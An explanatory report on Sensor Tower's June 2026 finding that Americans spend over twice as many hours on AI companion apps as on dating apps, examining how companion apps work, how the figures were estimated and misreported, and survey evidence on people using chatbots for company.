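# Time Spent on AI Companions and Dating Apps in the United States: The June 2026 Finding and the Evidence on Mental Health

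## Companion apps, general-purpose assistants and dating apps

In June 2026 the market-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans spend more than twice as many hours on AI companion apps as on dating and social discovery apps. DatingNews, a site covering the dating industry, reported Sensor Tower's figures as about 705 million hours and 280 million hours, respectively.

An AI companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, offers ongoing conversation with an AI character presented as a friend, a partner or a fictional persona. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot for many tasks, including writing, programming and answering questions. News coverage of the estimate has not always distinguished between them. GDA's *Los estadounidenses pasan más del doble de tiempo con asistentes virtuales* (2026), a story from the Argentine daily La Nación, uses "virtual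 assistants" in its headline for what Sensor Tower had counted as companions. Most readers would take "virtual assistants" to include ChatGPT.

### How a companion app works

Every current companion app relies on a large language model, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, defines as an algorithm that learns from large amounts of data and writes sentences by predicting which words typically go together. On its own, such a model has no fixed character and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To supply a character and memory, the app combines each new message with a description of the character, some stored facts about the user and the recent conversation. The model continues this text, and the app displays the continuation as the character's reply.

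A character's description is called its persona. Hwb's guide for families, *Character.AI*, explains that each character on the site has its own personality and background, and that any user can create one for other people to talk to. Some imitate real people, and many come from fiction. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a scan of 110 platforms, pieced together a ranking of the site's most popular characters and found that half of the top ten came from existing anime and games. Some of the time people spend on "companion" apps is therefore closer to interactive fan fiction than to courtship. Replika's companion, by contrast, changes according to how its user talks to it. Replika combines its own language models with other companies' models and dialogue scripted by its staff.

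Memory is the harder engineering problem. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and months of daily conversation exceed what it can use well. Character.AI carries over information from recent chats and lets users choose facts that a character should always have available. More elaborate systems organise conversations before storing them. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a summary of each session, records of particular episodes, and a running profile of the user. Across four language models, it scored 11.4 per cent higher for emotional intelligence than a version given the whole raw history. The company that makes the system ran the test, and a language model did the scoring, so the test assessed how the replies read and did not measure how users felt. Two other memory systems also beat the raw history, which suggests that the benefit comes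 from organising or filtering old conversations in general.

Many apps add a voice, a face and pictures. Character.AI users can have voice calls with characters, and paying Replika users can customise an avatar and receive "selfies" from it. Some companions also message users first. A timer starts the model while the user is away, and the model then either writes a message or sends nothing.

### Where assistants become companions

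Assistants increasingly share features with companion apps. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, and found that both groups had mechanisms for memory, timed wake-ups and unprompted messages. The companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, wrote diary-like accounts of the character's day during the user's absence, and treated the relationship as reason enough to get in touch. The assistants used the same mechanisms to keep track of unfinished tasks. Feng, Xiao and Shen did not run the code, and they excluded commercial products whose code is secret, so Replika or Character.AI may work somewhat differently.

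Users can also turn a general-purpose assistant into a companion themselves. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, all using general-purpose models. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they began. The interviews show that this can be done without much technical skill, but they can't show how often it happens, because the researchers sought out people who had done it.

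The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini call such use rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Qian and colleagues estimate that between 3.4 and 39.8 per cent of assistant use involves building a one-sided relationship, depending on what is counted. The low figure includes only conversations that Anthropic classed as affective or as companionship and roleplay. The high figure combines OpenAI's categories for emotional support, roleplay and casual small talk, so it includes even a chat with ChatGPT about the weather.

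Even a small share of assistant users seeking company could matter, because assistants have many more users than companion apps. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 44 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT and 3 per cent had used Character.AI. If one in fifteen ChatGPT users went to it for company, there would be about as many of them as adults who had used Character.AI for any purpose.

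Some products are both general-purpose assistants and companion apps. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions and generates images, but it also has companion characters. The *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, describes these as persistent characters with distinct personalities, some of them explicitly for romantic or sexual interaction. When the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025, it questioned OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Snap and xAI as well as Character.AI's maker.

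A total for companion apps alone leaves out people who confide in ChatGPT and includes people who use Character.AI to act out scenes from a favourite series.

### Dating apps, and how each product earns money

On a typical dating app, a user posts photographs and a short profile, browses other profiles and signals interest in some of them. If the interest is mutual, the app opens a private chat, and the two may arrange to meet. Social discovery apps help people meet strangers for friendship or conversation as well as romance. Sensor Tower combined the hours spent on both kinds of app, so a fall in the total does not necessarily mean that people are looking for partners less. The total also excludes time spent on dates, whereas time with an AI companion is spent entirely inside the app.

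Dating apps are usually free to join but charge for subscriptions and for extras such as greater visibility or a list of people who have already shown interest. Dating was among the largest sources of in-app purchases outside games in 2025, along with social media and streaming video, according to mmminimal's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games*, a repost of a Sensor Tower release.

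Companion apps also sell subscriptions, and users are often paying for the relationship itself. A Replika Pro subscription lets the user set the companion's status to "Romantic Partner" and unblurs its romantic photographs. According to eSafety, the Australian online-safety regulator, gifts and coins that users buy in the app also affect the chatbot's mood. The developers of a smaller app, Linky AI, took in about $700,000 in a single month, according to Sensor Tower figures in Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

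Character.AI is mostly free. Its finances became public when its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, citing 404 Media's account of the chief executive's court declaration. The company introduced advertising in the app in mid-2025, and *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month over thirteen months. Even so, computing alone had cost about $10 million a month in 2025, nearly twice the company's highest monthly revenue from all sources.

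Time spent in an app is a poor guide to its commercial success, because each reply from a language model costs money to produce and a subscriber who talks for ten hours pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes. Longer use can bring in more revenue if the app carries adverts, since it can show more of them. General-purpose assistants earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and sales to businesses, but they are also moving towards advertising. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) notes that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

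### Total hours, users and hours per user

Sensor Tower compared the total hours that all users spend in each category. That total is the number of users multiplied by the average hours per user, so it can rise even if one of the two falls.

Suppose a hypothetical app has 1,000,000 users who average 10 hours each in a quarter, for a total of 10 million hours. A year later, it has 800,000 users who average 25 hours each, for a total of 20 million. The total has doubled even though the app has a fifth fewer users, so a headline about the hours would give the false impression that the habit was spreading through the population.

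The average can also mislead. Suppose that 700,000 of the remaining users spend only 5 hours each, and the other 100,000 spend 165 hours each, nearly two hours a day. The total is still 20 million hours and the average is still 25, but no one spends close to 25 hours. Concerns about heavy use would apply to the 100,000, and neither the total nor the average shows that this group exists.

| Invented app | Users | Average hours per user | Total hours |
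|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 million |
| Second year | 800,000 | 25 | 20 million |

Real figures for how fast AI apps are growing also depend on the measure used. In 2025, worldwide downloads of AI apps doubled, revenue tripled and hours of use rose about 3.6-fold, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, a summary of another Sensor Tower report.

Researchers can also substitute a share of users for a share of use. Qian and colleagues attributed 17.65 per cent of Snapchat's traffic to its chatbot because about 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users talk to it. This method counts all of those users' Snapchat activity as chatbot use, even for someone who asks the bot one question a month and spends the rest of the time messaging friends.

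### Reading the research on loneliness and mental health

Hours of use alone cannot establish whether AI companions reduce the time users spend with other people (which researchers call displacement) or whether the companions harm or help them. Answering those questions requires studies of the users themselves.

Two things correlate when they tend to rise and fall together. Researchers usually express the strength of the link as a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The La Nación story that GDA carried cites research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which daily voice conversations with ChatGPT correlated with greater loneliness. From this, the story concludes that heavy reliance on such tools can displace human connection. That may be right, but the same correlation could appear if lonely people turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, or if something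 else, such as a move to a new city, leads to both the loneliness and the chatting.

A selection effect is a misleading association that arises because people who choose to use something already differ from those who do not. If companion apps attract people who are already lonelier, their users will score as lonelier than other people even if the apps have no effect or help a little. Selection can also make an app look better than it is, because a survey of current users leaves out everyone who tried it, disliked it and deleted it.

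A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning each participant by chance to a companion app or to some other activity. The two groups should then be alike on average at the start, so a later difference that is too large to put down to luck must come from the assignment. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned. If they randomly assign people to voice or text but let them talk for as long as they like, the comparison of voice with text is sound, but any link between long use and loneliness is still a correlation with the same rival explanations. The result also depends on the alternative activity, since a chatbot may be better than sitting alone but worse than calling a friend.

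Studies measure their outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size. The commonest version for two groups, Cohen's d, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and two groups' averages differ by 2 points, the effect size, d, is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When d is 0.2 and scores are bell-shaped, the groups overlap almost completely. About 58 per cent of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Statistical significance concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference, not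 how large the difference is, so a very large study can detect an effect too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

Researchers measure loneliness with questionnaires. The most widely used is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose full version has twenty items, each with four answers from "never" to "often", for a total between 20 and 80. A short form asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer earns one to three points, so the total runs from 3 to 9. None of the three questions uses the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Other studies ask people to rate how lonely they feel at that moment, before and after a conversation. A lower rating after fifteen minutes with a chatbot is a real change in mood, but the person's UCLA score could still be unchanged a month later.

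## What the June 2026 report found

The comparison with dating apps is a small part of a long report on the AI market. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) came out on 16 June and covers generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound on request. The press release leads with growth in the use of AI apps, record spending on them and ChatGPT's billionth monthly user, and doesn't mention companions or dating. Huang's summary for the company's blog presents ChatGPT's rivals, AI shopping agents and advertising as the main stories, and doesn't mention companions either.

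The reported hours are approximate and come from news accounts of a chart in the full report. DatingNews gives figures for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and other accounts add the third quarter of 2025. All the figures are U.S. estimates, scaled up from a panel of people whose device use a company records.

| Quarter | Companion apps (million hours) | Dating and social discovery apps (million hours) | Ratio | Gap (million hours) |
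|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 580 | 330 | 1.76 | 250 |
| Q3 2025 | 715 | under 300 | over 2.38 | over 415 |
| Q1 2026 | 705 | 280 | 2.52 | 425 |

Averaged over the US population of about 340 million, 705 million hours is about two hours per person in three months, or less than a minute and a half a day. The dating and social discovery total is about half a minute a day. Most Americans use neither kind of app, so users spend far longer on them than these averages, but both totals are small compared with the time Americans spend on their phones.

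The headline claim does not depend on rounding. If each figure for early 2026 were off by up to 10 million hours either way, the ratio would still be between about 2.4 and 2.65. The same allowance for early 2025 gives a range of about 1.7 to 1.85, so rounding can't explain the rise over the year either. Errors in the underlying estimates could be much larger than the rounding errors.

### Where the rise in the ratio came from

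Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, companion hours grew by 125 million, or about 22 per cent. Dating and social discovery hours fell by 50 million, or about 15 per cent. The ratio between them grew by 43 per cent, and it splits into two factors:

2.52 / 1.76 ≈ (705 / 580) × (330 / 280) ≈ 1.216 × 1.179 ≈ 1.43

The first factor is the growth of companion apps and the second is the decline of dating and social discovery apps. Each accounts for roughly half of the rise (54 per cent for companions and 46 per cent for dating, comparing their logarithms, which is the usual way to divide up a product). Either change alone would have been enough for the headline. If dating hours had stayed at 330 million, the ratio would have reached 2.14, and if companion hours had stayed at 580 million, it would have reached 2.07.

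Growth in companion app use explains more of the change in the gap in hours than of the change in the ratio. The gap widened by 175 million hours, and companion apps accounted for 125 million of those, or 71 per cent. DatingNews uses this measure when it describes the gap as having become a "chasm". Both measures are valid, but a reader who sees only the ratio may not realise that nearly half of its rise comes from people spending less time on dating and social discovery apps, which could have happened without AI companions.

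DatingNews also describes people as "pivoting away from dating apps towards AI companions". The totals can't show whether this happened. Even if all 50 million hours that dating and social discovery apps lost went to companions, they would account for only 40 per cent of the companions' 125 million extra hours. The other 60 per cent would have to come from somewhere else, such as television, games, sleep or time with friends. However, more than 50 million hours could have moved from dating apps to companions if other people took up dating apps in the same period, because the totals show only the net change.

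Companion hours rose by about 23 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2025 and then stopped rising. The difference between 715 million and 705 million hours is small enough to be rounding, so it is safest to treat use as flat from the summer of 2025 to the following spring. The ratio still rose slightly over those months, entirely because dating and social discovery hours fell. Seasonal differences could also hide some later growth if summer use was unusually high, for instance because students have more free time in July and August. Only the comparison between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 avoids this problem.

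By the third quarter of 2025, Americans were spending more than twice as long on companion apps as on dating and social discovery apps. The report made this public about nine months later.

Some outside evidence on dating apps is available, but it is mixed. Dating Pro's *AI companions just passed dating apps, 2 to 1*, a newsletter from a company that sells software for building dating sites, reports that Bumble's revenue fell by roughly 14 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That is close to the fall in hours, though revenue also depends on prices and on how many users pay. The newsletter also reports that Grindr grew by about 25 per cent a year over four years, so individual apps can do well even when the total is falling.

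### What else the report covered

DatingNews also reports that searches beginning with "AI" often continued with words such as "girlfriend", "friend", "character" or "conversation". It calls these internet searches, but they may have been app store searches, since Sensor Tower's chief executive refers in the press release to app downloads that follow searches for "AI". Someone who types "AI character" into an app store may be looking for Character.AI. The word "often" also does not show how common these searches were compared with searches for help with homework or photographs.

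The report also found that about 130 companion apps and about 80 dating apps added new AI features in 2026. Dating apps have used AI for safety checks, for example. If Sensor Tower assigns hours by app, time spent with a chatbot inside a dating app counts as dating time. The distinction between the two categories will become less informative as more dating apps add chatbots.

Sensor Tower also suggested that the gap exists because a successful match gives people a reason to leave a dating app, whereas an AI companion gives them a reason to keep using the app.

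### How the claim changed in retelling

La Nación's headline is the clearest case of a changed category. It refers to virtual assistants, but the body of the story, which GDA carried, uses the Spanish for "artificial intelligence companions". On La Nación's own site, the story also had a subheading about "AI chatbots", a third and broader term. Sensor Tower treats assistants as a separate market, in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini took nearly 90 per cent of users' time in the first quarter of 2026.

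Taken literally, the headline is probably true but greatly understates the difference. Huang gives ChatGPT's average use as about 215 minutes per user per month, or nearly 11 hours a quarter. At that rate, 26 million American users would match all the hours spent on dating and social discovery apps, and 66 million would match the total for AI companions. Pew's February survey implies that well over 100 million US adults had used ChatGPT at some point. Not all of them use it every month, and the American average may differ from Huang's figure. Even so, Americans very likely spend several times as many hours on ChatGPT alone as on dating apps. Most of those ChatGPT hours go to work, study and everyday questions, so readers could learn almost nothing about companionship from the ratio.

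The rest of the La Nación story does little to correct the impression. It gives no hours for either category, so readers cannot check the headline. It says the finding is not new, because a March 2025 Harvard Business Review report ranked therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. But that ranking covered generative AI in general, while Sensor Tower measured time in one kind of app. The psychologists whose warnings fill much of the story also discuss AI broadly, not just companion apps. The story also describes companion apps as on the rise, which was true over the year but not over its second half.

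Another common mistake is to treat the ratio of hours as a ratio of users. One site wrote that "twice as many Americans" use AI companions as use dating apps. That does not follow from the hours, and the reverse could easily be true. If the average companion user spends five times as long in the app as the average dating-app user, then 2.5 times the total hours means half as many users.

Dating Pro makes a milder version of the same error by writing that companion apps have pulled ahead in "active use". In the app business, "active" usually refers to the number of users, such as how many open an app in a given month. According to the newsletter's title, companions "just" passed dating apps, but they were already 250 million hours ahead in early 2025. The title also leaves social discovery apps out of the comparison. Below the item, Dating Pro advertises its own kit for building an "AI girlfriend"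 app, so it has an interest in readers believing that companion apps have just overtaken dating apps.

An aggregator gave a figure of 6.7 billion hours, which does not fit the series. At the rate of early 2026, Americans would need more than two years to spend that long on companion apps.

Some accounts also combine findings from separate studies. DatingNews reports Sensor Tower's figures on hours and then a survey of about 1,000 singles by Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. It says that 47 per cent had a negative view of AI in romance and, "more specifically", that 51 per cent of women aged 18 to 24 would not date someone who uses a companion app. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) shows that these are answers to different questions. Two in five of all the singles surveyed would not date a companion app user, but DatingNews gives only the figure for young women,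 the group that objected most.

DatingNews then credits Sensor Tower with a survey in which 12 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the previous three months. Neither Sensor Tower's press release nor Axios' account of the Match Group survey includes that number, so its origin is uncertain. If it is correct, it is hard to reconcile with the claim about "twice as many Americans", because 12 per cent is a small minority of an age group that might be expected to be keen on such apps.

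### Whether companion hours doubled

According to DatingNews, Sensor Tower found that worldwide time on AI companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026. That growth rate very probably applies to all generative AI apps, a wider category that includes heavily used assistants such as ChatGPT. In its press release, Sensor Tower projected that worldwide time on all generative AI apps would rise from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 to 36 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09.

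The American figures also make it less likely that companion use doubled worldwide. US companion hours grew by 22 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If Americans accounted for a quarter of the world's companion hours at the start of that year, hours in all other countries combined would have had to grow by about 126 per cent for the worldwide total to double. Use could have grown that fast abroad, where many of the apps are newer, but nothing in the press release or Huang's summary suggests that Sensor Tower found this.

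DatingNews changed the period as well as the category. Sensor Tower compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, but DatingNews' phrase "more than doubled in the first half of 2026" sounds like growth between January and June. Part of the 2026 figure was a forecast, because Sensor Tower published it two weeks before the end of June. The doubling applied only to apps. Time on generative AI websites grew by 41 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to about 23 billion hours.

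Some of Sensor Tower's figures are easy to confuse because they measure overlapping things. On its download page, the company expects apps that mention AI terms to take in $12 billion from in-app purchases in the first half of 2026, while in its press release it expects just over $4 billion for AI apps. Both can be right, because the first group includes any photo editor or language course that mentions AI in its description. The press release also gives $1.3 billion as US spending on AI-themed digital adverts from January to May, but Huang gives the same amount as worldwide spending from January to March. One of the company's descriptions is probably wrong, though the two amounts could match by chance.

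## How the hours were estimated

Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, have good data on how long people use each app, but they don't publish it, so Sensor Tower estimates the hours from its panel.

### From one phone to a national total

The estimates start with data from free apps. Sensor Tower's *Responsibly Sourced Data* explains that the company publishes several of these, and that their users agree to supply data in exchange. One of them, StayFree, tracks screen time, so it must detect which app is open and for how long, which is what Sensor Tower wants to measure. When the company bought StayFree and a similar app, ActionDash, its *ActionDash StayFree acquisition announcement* promised that users could opt in or out of sharing anonymised usage data.

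The tracker records which app a panel member uses and for how long. The software removes anything that could identify the phone's owner before the record leaves the phone. Sensor Tower also uses differential privacy, which adds small random errors so that nobody can work out one person's behaviour from the results. These errors mostly cancel out in a total covering many people.

The next step is weighting. A panel never matches the population exactly, so statisticians count some members more heavily than others. If people aged 18 to 24 make up 24 per cent of a panel but 12 per cent of the population, each of them counts half as much as they would without weighting. A member's final weight is the number of people they represent. Someone with a weight of 500 who spends 20 hours on Character.AI in a quarter adds 10,000 hours to the national total. In its outline of the process, Sensor Tower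 calls its sample representative, but it doesn't give the weights or explain how it sets them.

Sensor Tower then combines the panel data with information from the app stores and other companies' datasets, runs the result through statistical models and tests it for quality. The *Data Usage Policy* of data.ai, an app-data firm now part of Sensor Tower, describes its product as the output of a "proprietary, advanced statistical model" and not as a survey. Sensor Tower also sells a product closer to the raw records, *Advanced Usage Insights*, which leaves out the "additional filtering" that the company applies to its other usage data. The 705 million companion hours for early 2026 are probably several steps removed from what the phones recorded, and outsiders can't tell how much each step changed the figure.

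The estimates may depend more on modeling for iPhones, which make up more than half of American smartphones. In Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026), the charts of American users by age and sex cover only Android users, which suggests that the panel provides less detail about iPhone owners.

Finally, Sensor Tower assigns each app to a category and adds up the estimated hours for all the apps in it.

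### Who is on the panel

For Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), the technology blogger John Gruber looked up the panel apps that Sensor Tower named and tried some of them. He concluded that the company could observe use of other companies' apps and websites through screen-time trackers, browser extensions and Adblock Luna, a free ad blocker that routes all of a device's traffic through its own servers. Sensor Tower's game Melody Run seemed to be of little use for this because phones prevent apps from observing one another.

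Gruber mainly objects that most people would never install these tools. Phones already have screen-time tracking built in, and StayFree and ActionDash advertise to people who want to break a phone addiction. He compares relying on data from their users to estimating how much the public drinks by polling alcoholics. On iPhones, Luna wasn't in the App Store, and users had to change their security settings to install it.

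This objection applies especially to companion apps. Someone trying to cut down on Character.AI has a good reason to install a screen-time tracker, so the panel could easily contain too many heavy companion users. But someone tired of Tinder has the same reason, and it isn't clear which group would be more over-represented. Weighting by age and sex wouldn't fix this, since a 22-year-old woman who installs StayFree may use her phone quite differently from one who doesn't.

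The panel has probably changed since 2023. Sensor Tower now also has My Data Manager, a data.ai app that monitors mobile data use. According to its description on Similarweb's *My Data Manager* page, the app collects users' app and web activity for market research. People who install it are less likely to be worried about phone addiction, but they may be unusual in other ways, such as having phone plans with tight data limits.

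Gruber also objects that nobody can check the results, whereas an election eventually shows whether a pollster was right. Sensor Tower tells investors that it compares its estimates with figures that listed companies report, and that the estimates consistently correlate with industry trends. Hedge funds pay for this data and would have little reason to keep paying if the trends were usually wrong. However, correlation is a better test of trends than of levels, because estimates that were always double the true figures would still correlate perfectly with them. Listed companies also tend to report revenue and users rather than hours, and the makers of Character.AI and Replika have never been listed, so this kind of check hardly covers companion apps.

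The models can also fail when an app grows very fast. After Meta's social network Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in 2023, Sensor Tower's managing director, Anthony Bartolacci, joked to CNBC that the launch had broken the company's models.

### When a biased panel still gives a sound ratio

A panel can be unrepresentative and still give the right ratio. Suppose the panel inflates companion hours by a factor a, and dating and social discovery hours by a factor b. Then:

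estimated ratio = (a / b) × true ratio

If panel members use their phones 30 per cent more than other people for everything, a and b are both 1.3, so both totals are too high but the ratio between them is correct.

The ratio is inaccurate if the panel over-represents one group of users more than the other. Suppose that 4 in 100 Americans use companion apps but 5 in 100 panel members do, and that users in the panel spend as long on them as users nationally. The panel would then overstate companion hours by 25 per cent. If the dating and social discovery figure is accurate, the true ratio for early 2026 would be 2.01, just enough to support "more than twice as many hours".

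| Hypothetical error in the early 2026 estimates | True companion hours (million) | True dating and social discovery hours (million) | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 705 | 280 | 2.52 |
| Both 25% too high | 564 | 224 | 2.52 |
| Companion hours 25% too high | 564 | 280 | 2.01 |
| Companion hours 25% too high, dating hours 10% too low | 564 | 311 | 1.81 |
| Companion hours 20% too low | 881 | 280 | 3.15 |

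An error of this size is quite possible in a panel of volunteers, so it is uncertain whether companion hours are more than double dating hours. The evidence that they are higher is much stronger, because the two totals would be equal only if the panel inflated companion hours about two and a half times as much as dating hours.

Trends are easier to estimate than levels, because a bias that stays the same does not distort the growth rate. If companion hours were 25 per cent too high in both early 2025 and early 2026, the true totals would be 464 million and 564 million, and growth would still be 22 per cent. But a change in the panel's membership can look like a change in behaviour. If the panel was accurate in early 2025 and over-represented companion users by 22 per cent a year later, there was no real growth. A new panel app could cause such a shift, and so could a wave of alarming news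 stories that led heavy companion users to install screen-time trackers. There is no sign that either happened that year, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

### What counts as a companion app

The press release and Huang's summary don't cover companions, so the best guide to the category is Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026*, published a few months before the June report. It lists Character.AI and PolyBuzz as examples of companions and puts Grok and Meta AI in a separate category for assistants.

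The rival firm Appfigures does define AI companion apps. According to Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (2025), it counts apps in which users interact with ready-made or user-created characters that are meant to have a real personality. By August 2025, it had found 337 such apps that were active and earning money worldwide, 128 of them released that year. With so many new apps, a total can grow partly because the firm has added apps to its list, and the models have little past data to use.

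The assistant total therefore probably includes time spent with Grok's companion characters and time spent talking to ChatGPT about a break-up. One in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

The hours probably also exclude websites, because Sensor Tower measures web use separately and categorises it differently. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) includes Character.AI in a chart of AI assistant sites, where its American visitors averaged 12.5 hours a month in early 2026, compared with 4.3 for ChatGPT's. At Character.AI's rate, every million visitors to its website would add 37.5 million hours a quarter, or about 5 per cent of the companion app total.

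Some companion services are mainly websites. *100 Gen AI Apps*, an earlier ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed JanitorAI, Spicychat and CrushOn among the most visited AI sites and described all three as uncensored companions. JanitorAI's site had one of the ten largest increases in hours of any website worldwide in 2025, according to Sensor Tower. By contrast, 88 per cent of Americans who use dating services do so only through apps. Leaving out the web therefore probably makes the ratio too low.

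It is also unclear whether the totals include people under 18. Sensor Tower's US age charts start at 18, but its totals may still include younger people's hours. Dating apps generally admit only adults, so excluding minors would mostly reduce the companion figure.

*State of Mobile 2026* groups dating apps such as Tinder with social discovery apps such as Litmatch and Azar. Dating apps alone must account for fewer than the combined 280 million hours, so comparing AI companions only with dating apps would give a ratio higher than 2.52. The trend could also differ, because social discovery apps might account for a disproportionate share of the 15 per cent fall in the combined total.

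### Checking the dating figures

Dating companies' own accounts offer a partial check. Match Group had 13.8 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). The same site's *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026) gives 3.08 million for Bumble. Both companies had fewer paying users than a year earlier.

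| Company | Paying users, Q3 2025 | Paying users, Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Group | 14.5 million | 13.8 million | −5% |
| Bumble | 3.58 million | 3.08 million | −14% |

Together, the two companies lost about 7 per cent of their payers. This supports Sensor Tower's finding that dating apps are in decline, but the fall is only about half as large as the fall in hours. The payer figures are worldwide and cover a year that ended six months later than the year used for hours. The later date probably matters little for Match Group, which had been losing payers at about the same rate for two years. A bigger difference is that many people use dating apps without paying. Hours will fall faster than payers if these more casual users are leaving faster than subscribers, or if subscribers are spending less time swiping.

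Estimates of app use from another firm, Apptopia, are harder to reconcile with Sensor Tower's. Apptopia's *Privacy Policy* indicates that the firm collects data through partners' apps, so its panel should have different biases from Sensor Tower's. Apptopia's *Time Spent on Social Media Eclipses Entertainment* reports that dating's share of Americans' mobile time fell by only about 0.04 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2026. It groups dating with several other small categories, all of which stayed within about 0.2 points of their earlier share, and concludes that they have not meaningfully changed position.

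A fall of 0.2 points, however, would have eliminated most of dating's share of mobile time. Apptopia doesn't give that share, but its other figures allow a rough calculation. Entertainment started with about a third of all mobile time and lost nearly 2 points of share even though its hours grew by 32 per cent, so total mobile time must have grown by about 40 per cent. Dating hours grew by only 17 per cent, so dating's share shrank to about 84 per cent of its earlier level (1.17 / 1.40). If that 16 per cent drop equals 0.04 points, dating's share fell from about 0.24 per cent to about 0.20 per cent.

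Both firms therefore show dating apps taking a smaller share of mobile time, but they disagree about the hours. Apptopia's 17 per cent rise over three years is consistent with Sensor Tower's 15 per cent fall in the last year only if dating hours grew by about 38 per cent in the first two. That is hard to believe, because Match Group and Bumble were losing paying users for at least part of that time. Apptopia may count social discovery apps in another category, which could explain some of the difference. The firms also seem to disagree about total mobile time. Apptopia's figures imply that Americans' mobile time grew by about 12 per cent a year, while Sensor Tower found only a modest increase in 2025. If Apptopia's panel overstates growth in all phone use, its figure for dating hours will be too high, but dating's share of the total could still be about right.

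Apptopia's figures suggest that Sensor Tower's dating total is about the right size. If 300 million Americans use their phones for 3.6 hours a day, which is Sensor Tower's average across 80 countries, then 0.20 per cent of that time is a little under 200 million hours a quarter. Sensor Tower's 280 million also includes social discovery, so the two estimates are reasonably close. The companion total can't be checked in the same way, because Apptopia counts AI chatbots together with web browsers and gives no separate figure for companions.

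## How many people use AI for company

About one American adult in 25 uses a chatbot for companionship, and about one in ten uses one for emotional support. Some surveys give much higher figures, including 27 per cent of adults and 72 per cent of teenagers, mostly because they count different things.

The best evidence on adults is in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked whether they ever use AI chatbots for each of nine purposes. Four per cent said they use them for companionship and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice, compared with 42 per cent for finding information and 25 per cent for fun. Of about 268 million adults, that is roughly 11 million for companionship and 27 million for emotional support or advice. Because the question asked about any use, these figures include people who use chatbots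 this way only twice a year as well as those who do so every night.

The age breakdowns come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), except the one for Character.AI, which comes from Pew's chart of the chatbots people use.

| Share of US adults who ever use | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
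| Chatbots for companionship | 4% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Character.AI | 3% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

People in their thirties and forties are almost as likely as people in their twenties to use a chatbot for companionship, but they are noticeably less likely to use Character.AI. In the older group, twice as many people use a chatbot for companionship as use Character.AI at all. Many of them must therefore be using another chatbot for company, most likely ChatGPT because it is so widely used.

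### Where the figure of 27 per cent comes from

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center classes 27 per cent of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The term covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including companionship when lonely, romantic chat, discussing feelings and entertainment. Someone who had used one only for entertainment, such as asking ChatGPT for a funny poem, would therefore count.

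Lee Rainie and Jason Husser (2026), who directed the survey, also give the results for each purpose. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users from 18 to 22 May 2026, and the final sample included 1,000 who qualified. Nearly all the published percentages describe those 1,000 people, so they must be multiplied by 0.27 to estimate how common something is overall.

| In the past six months | Share of the 1,000 | Share of all adult internet users | Nearest Pew figure |
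|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for entertainment | 66% | 18% | 25% |
| Discussed feelings with AI | 32% | 9% | 10% |
| Used AI for company when lonely | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% | none |
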